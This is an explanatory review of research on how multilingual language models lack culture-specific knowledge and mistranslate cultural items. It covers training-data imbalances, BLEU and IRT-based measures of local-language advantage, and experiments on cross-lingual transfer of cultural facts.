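# Cultural knowledge gaps in multilingual language models and the translation bias they produce

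## What culture-specific knowledge is and how it enters a translation

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. These collections contain many languages, so a single model can translate between them without a separate translator for each pair. A model translates from a source language into a target language, and each pair of languages has two directions, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese.

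Translating requires knowing a language's vocabulary and grammar, as well as what its speakers eat, what their offices and festivals are, and whom they quote. A culture-specific item is a word or phrase for something particular to one culture, such as a dish, custom, institution, allusion or idiom, with no ready equivalent in another. In *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sort these items into five categories taken from the translation theorist Peter Newmark: ecology; material culture; social culture; organisations, customs and ideas; and gestures and habits.

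*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanMT, a test built from sentences in novels, and gives two examples. In the first, a Chinese sentence describes a woman playing the pipa, a four-stringed lute. "She is playing the pipa" is a good translation. "She is picking at her banjo" is fluent English, but it replaces the pipa with an American instrument. The second is a Chinese saying about a warlord of the late Han dynasty, literally "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives". English speakers say "speak of the devil" on the same occasion, and most English readers of a word-for-word translation wouldn't know who Cao Cao is.

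Substituting something familiar ruins the pipa sentence but makes the Cao Cao one work, so neither always keeping foreign references nor always replacing them is a good general rule. The translator has to know that the specific instrument matters in the first sentence, while the meaning of the saying doesn't depend on Cao Cao himself.

This kind of knowledge differs from values. The question of what a pipa is has a right answer, whereas a population holds a range of opinions on abortion or religion, and a model's answers may match that range well or badly. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They found no consistent link between how well models handle a language and how closely their answers agree with national survey answers. Replacing a pipa with a banjo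 is a failure of knowledge, which a survey of values would not detect.

### How a model translates

A language model represents words as numbers and transforms those numbers through a series of layers. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that translation mostly reuses the mechanisms of ordinary reading and writing. On their account, the early layers turn the source sentence into language-independent features, and the later layers produce the target sentence from those features.

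As part of their evidence, the researchers used a simple formula to predict translation quality in each direction from the model's ability in the source language and its ability in the target language, across 18 languages. When ability was measured by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the formula explained 74% of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages barely improved the fit. Scores on a grammar test explained much less (29% and 24%), partly because both models already scored near the top in many languages. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama extra training on Xhosa, with some English, French and German mixed in but no translations. Its Xhosa-to-English score rose from 16.8 to 24.8, compared with 24.9 after training on paired Xhosa and English sentences.

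If this is right, a model that has learnt about the pipa from Chinese text alone can in principle use that knowledge when writing Spanish, even if its training data never included the word in a Chinese–Spanish sentence pair. By the same logic, a gap in that knowledge will harm translation into every target language. However, the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the quality score was BLEU, which barely changes when one noun is wrong.

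Researchers also disagree about how neutral the middle stage is. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models trained without a dominant language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds the shared space largely centred on English. The dispute matters for culture-specific items because, in an English-centred space, a Chinese word with no English counterpart might be pulled towards the nearest English concept even when the target language is Spanish. This is a conjecture, but it would explain many translations that replace a culture-specific item with a more familiar one, such as a banjo.

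### Why the training text covers some cultures thinly

Languages do not appear on the web in proportion to their numbers of speakers. The usual measure is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Common Crawl (2024) says that its data has always leaned towards English. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that English accounts for 42% of the archive's pages but 18% of the world's speakers.

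The disproportion is larger further down the list. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services firm RWS, lists Czech with 10 million speakers and 1.15% of pages, and Tamil with 85 million speakers and 0.049%. That is roughly 200 times as much Czech as Tamil per speaker, though language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. A language with little digital text available for training is called a low-resource language. Across 53 models, from GPT-4o to Grok 4.3, translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of pages (0.86), and the penalty for low-resource languages has been shrinking with newer releases.

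A language with a small share of web pages can still have a lot of text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) points out that Persian, with 0.7% of pages in a July 2026 crawl, can hardly be said to lack digital text. For languages of that size and larger, the content of the text matters more than the amount.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Command A, to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets by cultural content and by the place they describe. About 65% of the samples from a large multilingual web collection, the kind of data used in the first stage of training, had cultural content. The figure was 12% in a dataset for the next stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and 0.8% in one for training step-by-step reasoning. Most of what a model learns about customs and dishes therefore has to come from the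 first stage. The researchers leave open whether the later stages cause a model to lose any of that knowledge.

Coverage of countries is uneven even within one large language. Among Spanish samples with cultural content and an identifiable location, 31.5% concerned Spain, 13.5% Mexico and 4% Chile. In Portuguese, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. A model can therefore have plenty of Spanish data but rather little cultural content for a locale (a language as used in one country) such as Chilean Spanish. These location figures are more reliable than the 65% and 12% figures, because human annotators and the labelling model agreed well on places in most of the languages checked, but often poorly on what counts as cultural.

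None of this gives the training mix of the strongest commercial models. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists an English share of 89.7% for Llama 2, an old open model, but notes that the details for GPT-4 are not public. Knowledge gaps in closed models therefore have to be found by testing. A knowledge gap can be a difference in what a model knows about two cultures, or a difference in what it can recall about one culture when asked in two languages. "Knows" means only that the model reliably produces the right answer when asked.

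### Four steps at which a translation can fail

Between the Chinese characters for pipa and an English word, four things have to go right.

1. **Recognising the item.** The model has to treat the phrase as something special. CanMT's bad version of the Cao Cao saying, "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives", is what comes of reading an idiom as an ordinary sentence.
2. **Knowing what it means.** Another CanMT sentence has a man walking ten *li*, a Chinese unit of about half a kilometre. "About five kilometers" is right. "Ten miles" correctly takes the word for a distance and then more than triples it.
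3. **Choosing a strategy.** The item can stay as it is, with or without an explanation, or give way to something the reader already knows.
4. **Wording the result.** The chosen solution still has to come out as good prose in the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that models often reach the correct concept in their middle layers, in some other language, and then fail to express it in the one requested.

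*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from inside the models for treating the last step as separate. In three families of open models, the researchers found that some small components preserve the meaning and others produce the target language, and that disabling either set selectively disrupts its function.

The finished translation seldom shows which step failed. "Banjo" could come from a model that lacks knowledge of the pipa, or from one that has this knowledge but substitutes a familiar instrument. Yao and colleagues list copying, where the source word stays in the translation, as a common error, yet "pipa" is itself a copied word and the best choice available. To tell these cases apart, testers have to question the model about the item directly as well as look at the translation. A model has a knowledge-application gap when it can pick the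 right rendering in a test but does not use it when translating. Yuan and colleagues found this gap in the models they probed.

Newmark also supplies the terms for the third step, strategy. Semantic translation stays close to the source, preserving what the author wrote and adding nothing. Communicative translation aims for a text that reads naturally to the target reader and has the same function as the original. A semantic translation of the Cao Cao saying keeps the warlord, while a communicative one uses the devil instead. Similarly, "pipa" stays "pipa" in a semantic translation but might become "a Chinese lute" in a communicative one. The better choice depends on the translation's purpose. A reader of a classic novel may want the foreign detail, while a diner reading a menu needs to know what the dish is. Localisation goes further and changes a text's content or wording to suit readers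 or settings in a particular country.

Anyone who scores translations favours one approach to translation over another, knowingly or not. One of the two measures in Yao and colleagues compares two versions by how easy they are for a native speaker to understand. This criterion is sensible, but it inherently favours communicative translation.

### What the scores count

The oldest automatic scores compare a machine's output with a reference translation, a human translation that serves as the model answer. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions:

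BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the proportion of single words that match, p₂ the proportion of two-word runs, and so on. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise.

Take "She is playing the pipa" as the reference. The table uses single words and two-word runs only, to keep the sums short.

| Translation | Words matched | Two-word runs matched | Score |
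|---|---|---|---|
| She is playing the banjo | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 100 × √(0.80 × 0.75) = 77 |
| She is strumming a pipa | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 100 × √(0.60 × 0.25) = 39 |

The translation with the wrong instrument scores twice as high as the one with the right instrument. With the full formula, the wrong translation scores 67 and the correct one scores 0, because the correct one shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over hundreds of sentences, so no single case has such a drastic effect. But in a longer text, the banjo is one word among thousands, and the error barely lowers the score.

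The score chrF applies the same principle to sequences of characters. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending gets partial credit, which makes chrF fairer to languages with many word forms. The banjo sentence would still get credit for every letter of "She is playing the".

A model judge is a language model that scores translations in place of a human rater. It can miss errors such as "strumming a pipa". Burkert and colleagues note that a judge needs to be at least as good in the target language as the model it scores, that judges are least reliable in low-resource languages, and that they tend to score their own output higher. Their remedy is to have the model translate an English sentence into the target language and back, so that the judge only compares English with English. This method can miss failures on culture-specific items. If the model leaves "cannoli" in Latin letters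 in a Chinese translation, the word can come back intact and the translation can earn full marks, even though a Chinese reader would learn nothing from the word.

Researchers check a judge by comparing its ranking of translations with a human's, often with Kendall's tau. For every pair of translations they ask whether judge and human put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

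A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. If a human ranks three translations A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Variants of the formula adjust for ties. Two professional annotators in the CanMT study also fell short of 1, reaching about 0.45 on whether an item's meaning had survived. Tau measures only order, so a judge that marks every Tamil translation one point too low can still get a perfect tau within Tamil, even though its scores make the Tamil translations look worse than they are.

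### Bias and ordinary error

That last case is translation bias, a systematic difference in translation errors that depends on which culture, country or language the text comes from. This is bias in the statistical sense, as opposed to random error. Suppose a model translates 100 Chinese and 100 French dish names into English several times. If it gets about ten wrong in each group, with different ones wrong each time, it makes errors but isn't biased. If it consistently gets thirty of the Chinese names wrong and five of the French, it is biased. It is also biased if it makes the same number of mistakes in each group but they all lean one way, such as always turning Chinese dishes into American ones. A single mistranslation, such as the banjo, isn't enough to show whether a model is biased.

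Even a consistent difference between translation directions can come from a proficiency gap rather than from culture. A proficiency gap is a difference in how well a model handles two languages on questions that need no cultural knowledge. For example, a model may read Tamil less well than French and make mistakes even on plain sentences about the weather. A fair test of cultural knowledge has to measure this gap too, using culture-free questions in the same two languages. Otherwise, a wrong answer about a Tamil festival could be due to the model's weaker Tamil rather than to what it knows about the festival.

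## Testing what a model knows: local exam questions asked in two languages

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control to test whether a model recalls more about a culture in that culture's own language than in English. They tested about 80 models in 13 locales, using culture-specific questions, which need local knowledge, and culture-agnostic questions, which don't. Each model got both kinds in English and in the local language.

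### The questions

The culture-specific questions came from local exams and question banks. About 1,000 each were in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and 785 were in Greek. The other languages had far fewer, down to 75 for Polish and 73 for Japanese. Native speakers kept only questions that depend on local knowledge, such as a country's history, law, festivals or food. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the questions into English. Both versions named the country at the start, so the English version gave the same hint about the setting.

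The researchers took the culture-agnostic questions from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which translated MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, into 41 languages. Its annotators reviewed 2,850 of the questions and judged that 792 (28%) needed cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge, mostly about the United States and Europe. The other 2,058 became the culture-agnostic set, and about 45% of them concern science, technology and mathematics.

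All the questions were multiple choice with four options. For open models, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. For closed models, they took the chosen option from the written answer. Guessing would get 25% right, and they left out any model that did not exceed 35% on every set.

### From scores to abilities

Raw scores on the two sets don't compare well. A fall from 95% to 85% triples a model's errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% raises them by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its one-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

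P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit lower. The units are logits, so θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

Each model gets a separate ability for each question set in each language, but each question keeps a single difficulty in both languages. Comparing a model's log-odds on the same question in two languages gives (θ_local − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_local − θ_English, so the difficulty drops out. Zhang and colleagues define three gaps on this basis:

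- GlobalGap = θ_local − θ_English on the culture-agnostic questions
- LocalGap = θ_local − θ_English on the culture-specific questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures the proficiency gap. LocalGap reflects both that gap and any help the local language gives in recalling local facts. Subtracting one from the other should isolate that help.

For example, Telugu and Nepali, the two languages in the test with the least text available, have a mean GlobalGap of −1.22 and a mean LocalGap of −0.27, so their KnowledgeGap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model gets a question right half the time in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali falls to 23% if the question is culture-agnostic, but only to 43% if it is about local matters. The model does better in English on both kinds of question, so someone who looked only at the local ones would conclude that English was the better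 language to ask in. Zhang and colleagues argue that the local language does help with local facts, but that weak proficiency hides this benefit, which their title calls the masked advantage.

### English leads on general questions

The mean GlobalGap over all combinations of model and language was −0.79. With a gap of that size, a model that answers a culture-agnostic question correctly 50% of the time in English would do so about 31% of the time in the local language, and 90% would fall to about 80%. No model did better on these questions in the local language than in English, even when that language was French (−0.37) or Chinese (−0.44).

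LocalGap was positive on average for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but near zero or negative for most other languages. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of combinations. The table groups the languages by how much text they have, from least to most.

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
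| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Languages with more text tend to have a smaller proficiency gap (a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 languages), but KnowledgeGap shows no clear trend. The averages for small question sets are less certain than they appear in the table. With 73 Japanese questions, a single model's score could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

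### Which models have the advantage

A model's country of origin made a large difference. On Chinese, the six models from China had a mean KnowledgeGap of +1.44, compared with +0.74 for all the others. On Arabic, two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +1.25, compared with +0.65 for the others. On French, three French models averaged +1.05, compared with +0.75 for the others. Two models built for European languages in general had no such lead on French, Polish, Dutch and Greek. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a developer's choice of training text matters, not only the total amount of text in a language.

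Size also helped, but less consistently. LocalGap rose with the number of parameters in the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, rose gently in Gemma 3 and stayed roughly flat in Qwen 3. KnowledgeGap tended to rise and then level off, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked at around 9 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language with extra training: Krikri and Meltemi for Greek, Bielik-Minitron for Polish, PersianMind for Persian and AceGPT-v2 for Arabic. All five had a positive LocalGap, on average 0.52 above that of general models in the same language. KnowledgeGap also rose by 0.32 to 0.44 for Greek and Polish, but it fell by 0.16 for Persian and Arabic. The Persian and Arabic models therefore seem to have become better at the language without gaining a further advantage on local facts.

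The closed models, all from late 2025 and early 2026, were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had some of the smallest proficiency gaps in the study. In most combinations of model and language, they answered local questions better in the local language than in English, which is a positive LocalGap. A positive LocalGap is stronger evidence than a positive KnowledgeGap because it requires no subtraction or second set of questions.

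### Could translation produce the advantage?

The method assumes that translating a question leaves its difficulty unchanged. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using Global MMLU and 103 open models of under 20 billion parameters. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 31.8% of questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The mean size of the shift was 1.50 logits, more than any KnowledgeGap in the table above. The assumption is therefore false for many individual questions, but shifts in opposite directions partly cancel over a large set. A shift common to the whole set would distort the gaps, but Dhar and colleagues removed any such shift before measuring.

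The design of *The Masked Advantage* may raise KnowledgeGap across models and languages. The culture-agnostic questions began in English, so any loss in translation makes the local-language version harder and GlobalGap more negative. The culture-specific questions began in the local language, so any loss makes the English version harder and LocalGap more positive. Both losses increase KnowledgeGap. Suppose that a model has a true proficiency gap of −0.5 and no local-language advantage, and that translation loss shifts each gap by 0.3 logits. GlobalGap is then −0.8, LocalGap is −0.2 and KnowledgeGap is +0.6. Zhang and colleagues did not measure such a loss, so this is only an inference from the design, but a bias of this kind would also produce a positive gap for nearly every model and language.

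*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from translation errors by comparing answers to the same test questions in English and in DeepL translations into 20 European languages. Scores were 6 to 8 points lower when the translated question contained an error. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in about 63% of the translations, so the overall loss was about 4.3 points, or just under 0.2 logits near the middle of the scale. Even if this loss applied in both directions, it would account for about half of a typical KnowledgeGap.

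Machine translation lowers scores more on other material. *GAIA-v2-LILT* is a set of tasks in which AI agents search the web and read files over many steps. When human linguists corrected machine translations of the tasks into five languages, the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points (*GAIA-v2-LILT*, 2026). A gain of 10.9 points equals at least 0.4 logits. The effect on exam questions is probably smaller, because one mistranslated instruction can ruin a long task.

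Zhang and colleagues' main safeguard was to have native speakers rate every question translated into English. The researchers kept only those that could be answered correctly from the English alone. Before this filter, the share of outright errors ranged from zero for Telugu to 7% for Nepali, so a large loss in the culture-specific set is unlikely.

They ran no such check on the culture-agnostic set, whose quality depends on Global MMLU. Professional translators edited Global MMLU's Arabic, French and Hindi. Its Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali came from MMMLU, OpenAI's human translation. Volunteers corrected part of the Persian and Telugu, and the Dutch, Greek, Nepali and Polish were only machine-translated. The label "human translation" doesn't guarantee quality either. Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that MMMLU's Hindi read like old machine translation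 and was sometimes ungrammatical. In a blind comparison of 50 questions, they most often preferred a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Global MMLU doesn't use MMMLU's Hindi, but it takes ten other languages from MMMLU, including four in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Bad translation of the culture-agnostic questions probably inflates KnowledgeGap, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the advantage. If it were the main cause, KnowledgeGap should be largest in the machine-translated languages, and Zhang and colleagues' figures for general-purpose models don't show this. KnowledgeGap is about 0.5 for Greek and 0.76 for Polish, both machine-translated, compared with 0.70 for Arabic, 0.79 for French and 0.92 for Chinese.

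### What Persian stories lose in English

Exam questions tend to name the thing they ask about. *PerCul* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh et al., 2025) is a harder case for translation because its 592 multiple-choice questions are about short Persian stories that hint at a custom or object without naming it. In one story, a daughter comes home with top marks, and her mother fetches a small container, fills the room with fragrant smoke and circles her while reciting a prayer. The reader has to work out that the mother is burning *espand*, a seed, and not an incense stick, which is one of the wrong options. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.7%, compared with 93% for people.

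The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the stories and questions into English. The leading models of 2024 lost between 6.6 and 14.5 points. To find out why, the researchers went through the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered correctly in Persian and wrongly in English:

- In about 27%, the translation was wrong because English had no equivalent. Persian has separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and rock sugar, and all three became "sugar bowl".
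- In about 19%, the translation was correct but lost a cultural nuance, such as the meaning that Persians attach to respecting bread.
- In the remaining 54%, the translation was accurate and the model still got the answer wrong.

So in almost half of these cases, the English text lacked information needed to answer the question. In the rest, the information was all there, but the model used it less well in English. Translation loss can't account for this second group, so it supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But the percentages cover only the questions that changed from right to wrong. Some others changed from wrong to right, often because the translator had added an explanation, such as "Tombak (a type of Persian drum)" where the Persian had only *tombak*.

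### A history exam that avoids the problem

A cleaner comparison would use general and local questions that were both written in the local language. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) uses 550 questions from Lithuanian history exams, some about Lithuania and others about general history. All were written in Lithuanian and translated into English by the same method, so translation loss should largely cancel when the gap between languages on one set is subtracted from the gap on the other. Both sets also cover history, whereas *The Masked Advantage* compares local history and law with a set that is almost half science and mathematics.

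Kostiuk and colleagues reported only accuracies. Converting them to log-odds gives a rough KnowledgeGap, in the last column.

| Model | General history: Lithuanian / English | Lithuanian history: Lithuanian / English | Approximate KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% / 92% | 91% / 90% | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% / 90% | 74% / 80% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% / 85% | 76% / 78% | −0.04 |
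| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% / 74% | 47% / 57% | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% / 83% | 47% / 64% | +0.93 |

The advantage is practically zero for the three large models and between +0.30 and +0.66 for three other small models that Kostiuk and colleagues tested. With so few questions, chance could explain a difference of 0.1 or 0.2, but not the largest values.

Guessing is a likely source of error in KnowledgeGap. Suppose a model's weaker Lithuanian makes it lose a third of the answers it knows in English, whatever the topic, and it guesses among four options when it doesn't know. If it knows 80% of the general answers in English, its score falls from 85% in English to 65% in Lithuanian, a drop of 1.12 logits. If it knows only 30% of the answers about Lithuania, its score falls from 47.5% to 40%, a drop of 0.31. KnowledgeGap is then +0.81, even though asking in Lithuanian didn't help the model recall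 Lithuanian facts. The one-parameter formula has no term for guessing, so it can't correct for this. The same error could occur in *The Masked Advantage* wherever the local questions were harder than the general ones and the model was weak.

Guessing can shrink a drop in scores but can't turn it into a rise, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and the other closed models did better on local questions in the local language, or why models in general did so in Chinese and French. Those results are the most convincing part of the study, though they depend on the English versions being as clear as the originals. One Lithuanian exam given to models from 2024 can't show whether the advantage exists in newer models or other languages.

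### How the language of a question changes the answer

An earlier study, *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found a local-language advantage in raw scores. It adapted template questions about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool, to different countries. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English, but scores on questions about Iran were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English.

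The Persian result looks inconsistent with *PerCul*, where results were clearly worse in English. The choice of models explains at least part of the difference. Ying and colleagues' average included Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in its training data, while *PerCul*'s translation test used only leading models. In *The Masked Advantage*, general-purpose models had a Persian LocalGap of about −0.04, so their local-language advantage and proficiency gap roughly cancelled out. An average over many models can hide a local-language advantage in the best ones.

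The language of a question also affects the answer when the question doesn't mention any culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, and gave them to five small and mid-sized open models, including Qwen3-14B and Aya-32B, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. A model judge rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English. When the researchers translated all the answers into English and had the judge choose which culture each one reflected, it usually picked the culture associated with the original language. The judge had only six cultures to choose from, roughly one per language, so the result shows a tendency but is little evidence of how strong it is. In a separate test with factual questions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy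 on a given country also varied with the language of the question, by more than random changes to the prompt could explain.

One possible explanation is that the local language hints at which country the user has in mind. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it until the prompt names the culture. Naming it made a difference of more than 10% in most of the models tested. This can't fully explain the results in *The Masked Advantage*, because Zhang and colleagues named the country in both versions of each local question.

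None of these studies tested how well a model recalls local facts while translating. If the local language helps recall, a Telugu source text should make it easier for a model to recall what a Telugu festival involves. An English source text would lack this help, so a model translating from English into Telugu might miss a fact that it would recall in Telugu. Such an effect would also mean that the language-independent middle stage that Brinton and colleagues describe is not fully shared, since a fact stored there should be equally available from either language.

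### Knowledge that starts outside English

A model could recall Japanese facts best in Japanese and still know far less about Japan than about the United States. Ying and colleagues tested for this kind of gap by asking matching questions about Spain and the United States, all in Spanish. Llama-3-8B scored 58.9 on Spain and 74.5 on the United States, GPT-4o scored 76.5 and 77.6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.0 and 82.0. Most of the models knew more about American life than Spanish life even when asked in Spanish, but the difference was small for the strongest ones.

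The gap is much wider for obscure facts. *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) assigned each fact to a culture by finding the language in which its Wikipedia article first appeared. A hot spring whose article first appeared in Japanese, for example, counts as Japanese knowledge. The method needs no human annotators, and a manual check found that 96 of the 108 Japanese questions concerned something from Japan. GPT-5 wrote the questions from the articles and filtered them, and a language model translated them into English. The tested models had to give short answers without multiple-choice options.

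With its reasoning set to low, GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of the questions of English origin, 41% of those of Afrikaans origin, 27% of the Japanese ones and 12% of the Georgian ones. The open models scored far lower on questions from every language. Qwen3-235B, the largest of them, scored 17% on English-origin questions and 6.5% on Japanese ones.

Some of the Japanese errors came from the marking. The researchers checked all 79 of GPT-5's "wrong" answers by hand and found that 14 were right. Half of those 14 had been marked wrong because of differences in English or romanised spelling. In one case, GPT-5 named the Furo River. The answer key listed the name in Japanese characters with a literal English translation, "Ageless River", so GPT-5's answer was marked wrong even though it was the better English name. Counting the 14 answers as right would raise GPT-5's Japanese score from 27% to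 40%, still well below 65%.

The correction also affects the comparison between languages. GPT-5 scored 37% on the original Japanese questions, ten points more than its uncorrected English score but no higher than its corrected one. Some of its Japanese answers may have been wrongly marked too, so it is unclear from the test whether this is another local-language advantage.

The difference was larger between subjects with and without an English Wikipedia article. GPT-5 correctly answered 10 of the 19 Japanese questions (53%) whose subject also had an English article, and 19 of the 89 (21%) whose subject did not. An English article may have helped the model learn the fact, but people tend to write English articles about better-known subjects, which would be easier in any language. Haneda and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

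## How cultural facts spread between languages during training

Haneda and colleagues could not tell whether an English article helps a model learn a Japanese fact, because they could not see or change GPT-5's training text. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, avoided this problem by training their own small model. They started with English, added a second language, and measured how many cultural facts passed from each language to the other.

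### Paired and shuffled sentences

The researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, using the design of Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They started with the English Wikipedia, about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after deleting every non-Latin character. They then trained separate copies on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian text without Latin characters. This second stage used up to 750 million tokens, half from ordinary text and half from sentences with English translations.

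Each language had two versions of this second stage. One placed every sentence next to its translation in the same document. The other used the same sentences but shuffled them so that translations no longer appeared together. Both versions contained the same facts, so a difference in scores should come from pairing the translations.

The test consisted of fill-in-the-blank questions about Koreans in South Korea and Han Chinese, Tibetans, and Mongols in China, with roughly 270 to 600 questions for each community. The model's answer was whichever of four options made the sentence most probable. The paired version's lead over the shuffled version measured transfer from English when the questions were in Tibetan, and transfer from Tibetan when they were in English.

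Zhang, Liao and Feng present these results as accuracy curves over the course of training rather than as a single score for each direction. The table gives their reading of the curves. The last two columns show how many times an average test fact appears per 10 million documents.

| Community | English to own language | Own language to English | Mentions in English text | Mentions in own-language text |
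|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | clear | clear | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Han Chinese | clear | clear | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Tibetans | weak | clear | 1.5 | 92 |
| Mongols in China | weak | clear | 1.6 | 37 |

A separate test covered 1,000 people from English-speaking countries who had no Wikipedia page in any of the four languages. When asked in those languages about details such as birthplaces and occupations, the paired versions were on average 20% more accurate than the shuffled ones. However, the names stayed in Latin letters, which probably made the facts easier to recall.

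### Is frequency the reason?

Zhang, Liao and Feng attribute the asymmetry to frequency, because the more often a fact appears in one language's training text, the more likely it is to transfer to another. Tibetan documents mention the average Tibetan fact about 60 times as often as English ones do, so the Tibetan text has far more to transfer. The individual facts that transferred were also more frequent than average. Those that transferred from English appeared 9.0 times in the English text, compared with an average of 4.2 for all the test facts. In the other direction, the figures were 4.7 and 2.2.

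This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fact counted as transferred from English only if the model already got it right in English, and models tend to learn frequent facts first. The 9.0 could therefore reflect which facts the model had learnt, whether or not they transferred. A better test would compare learnt facts that transferred with those that didn't.

The weak transfer into Tibetan may also have other causes. English text mentions Tibetan facts about half as often as Korean ones, which is not a huge difference. But the model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, needs 91 tokens for an average Tibetan question and 18 for the same question in English. The same number of training tokens therefore holds much less Tibetan than Chinese, so the model may have learnt Tibetan badly.

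Other work suggests that script also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined facts that a model got right in a language even though they were rare in that language's training data. The answers to these facts mostly came from a small set of names, and transfer helped languages in Latin script more broadly. Asymmetry is not limited to low-resource languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that transfer from English to Japanese is often weaker than from Japanese to English.

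### Deleting facts from the training text

A more direct way to test whether a fact transferred between languages is to delete it from the training data in one of them. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. The model then had to choose among five similar answers. The table shows how often it answered correctly in Persian on facts it got right in English.

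| Persian training text | Also correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Sentences about the test subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text deleted | 61.6% |
| Complete | 59.7% |

Some facts crossed from English, since 39.9% is well above 27.5%, but most did not. More facts crossed for subjects mentioned often in English. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions stayed near the level of the model without Persian, while those with 1 to 10 million reached 51%. Even these frequently mentioned subjects did far better (82%) when the Persian text was complete.

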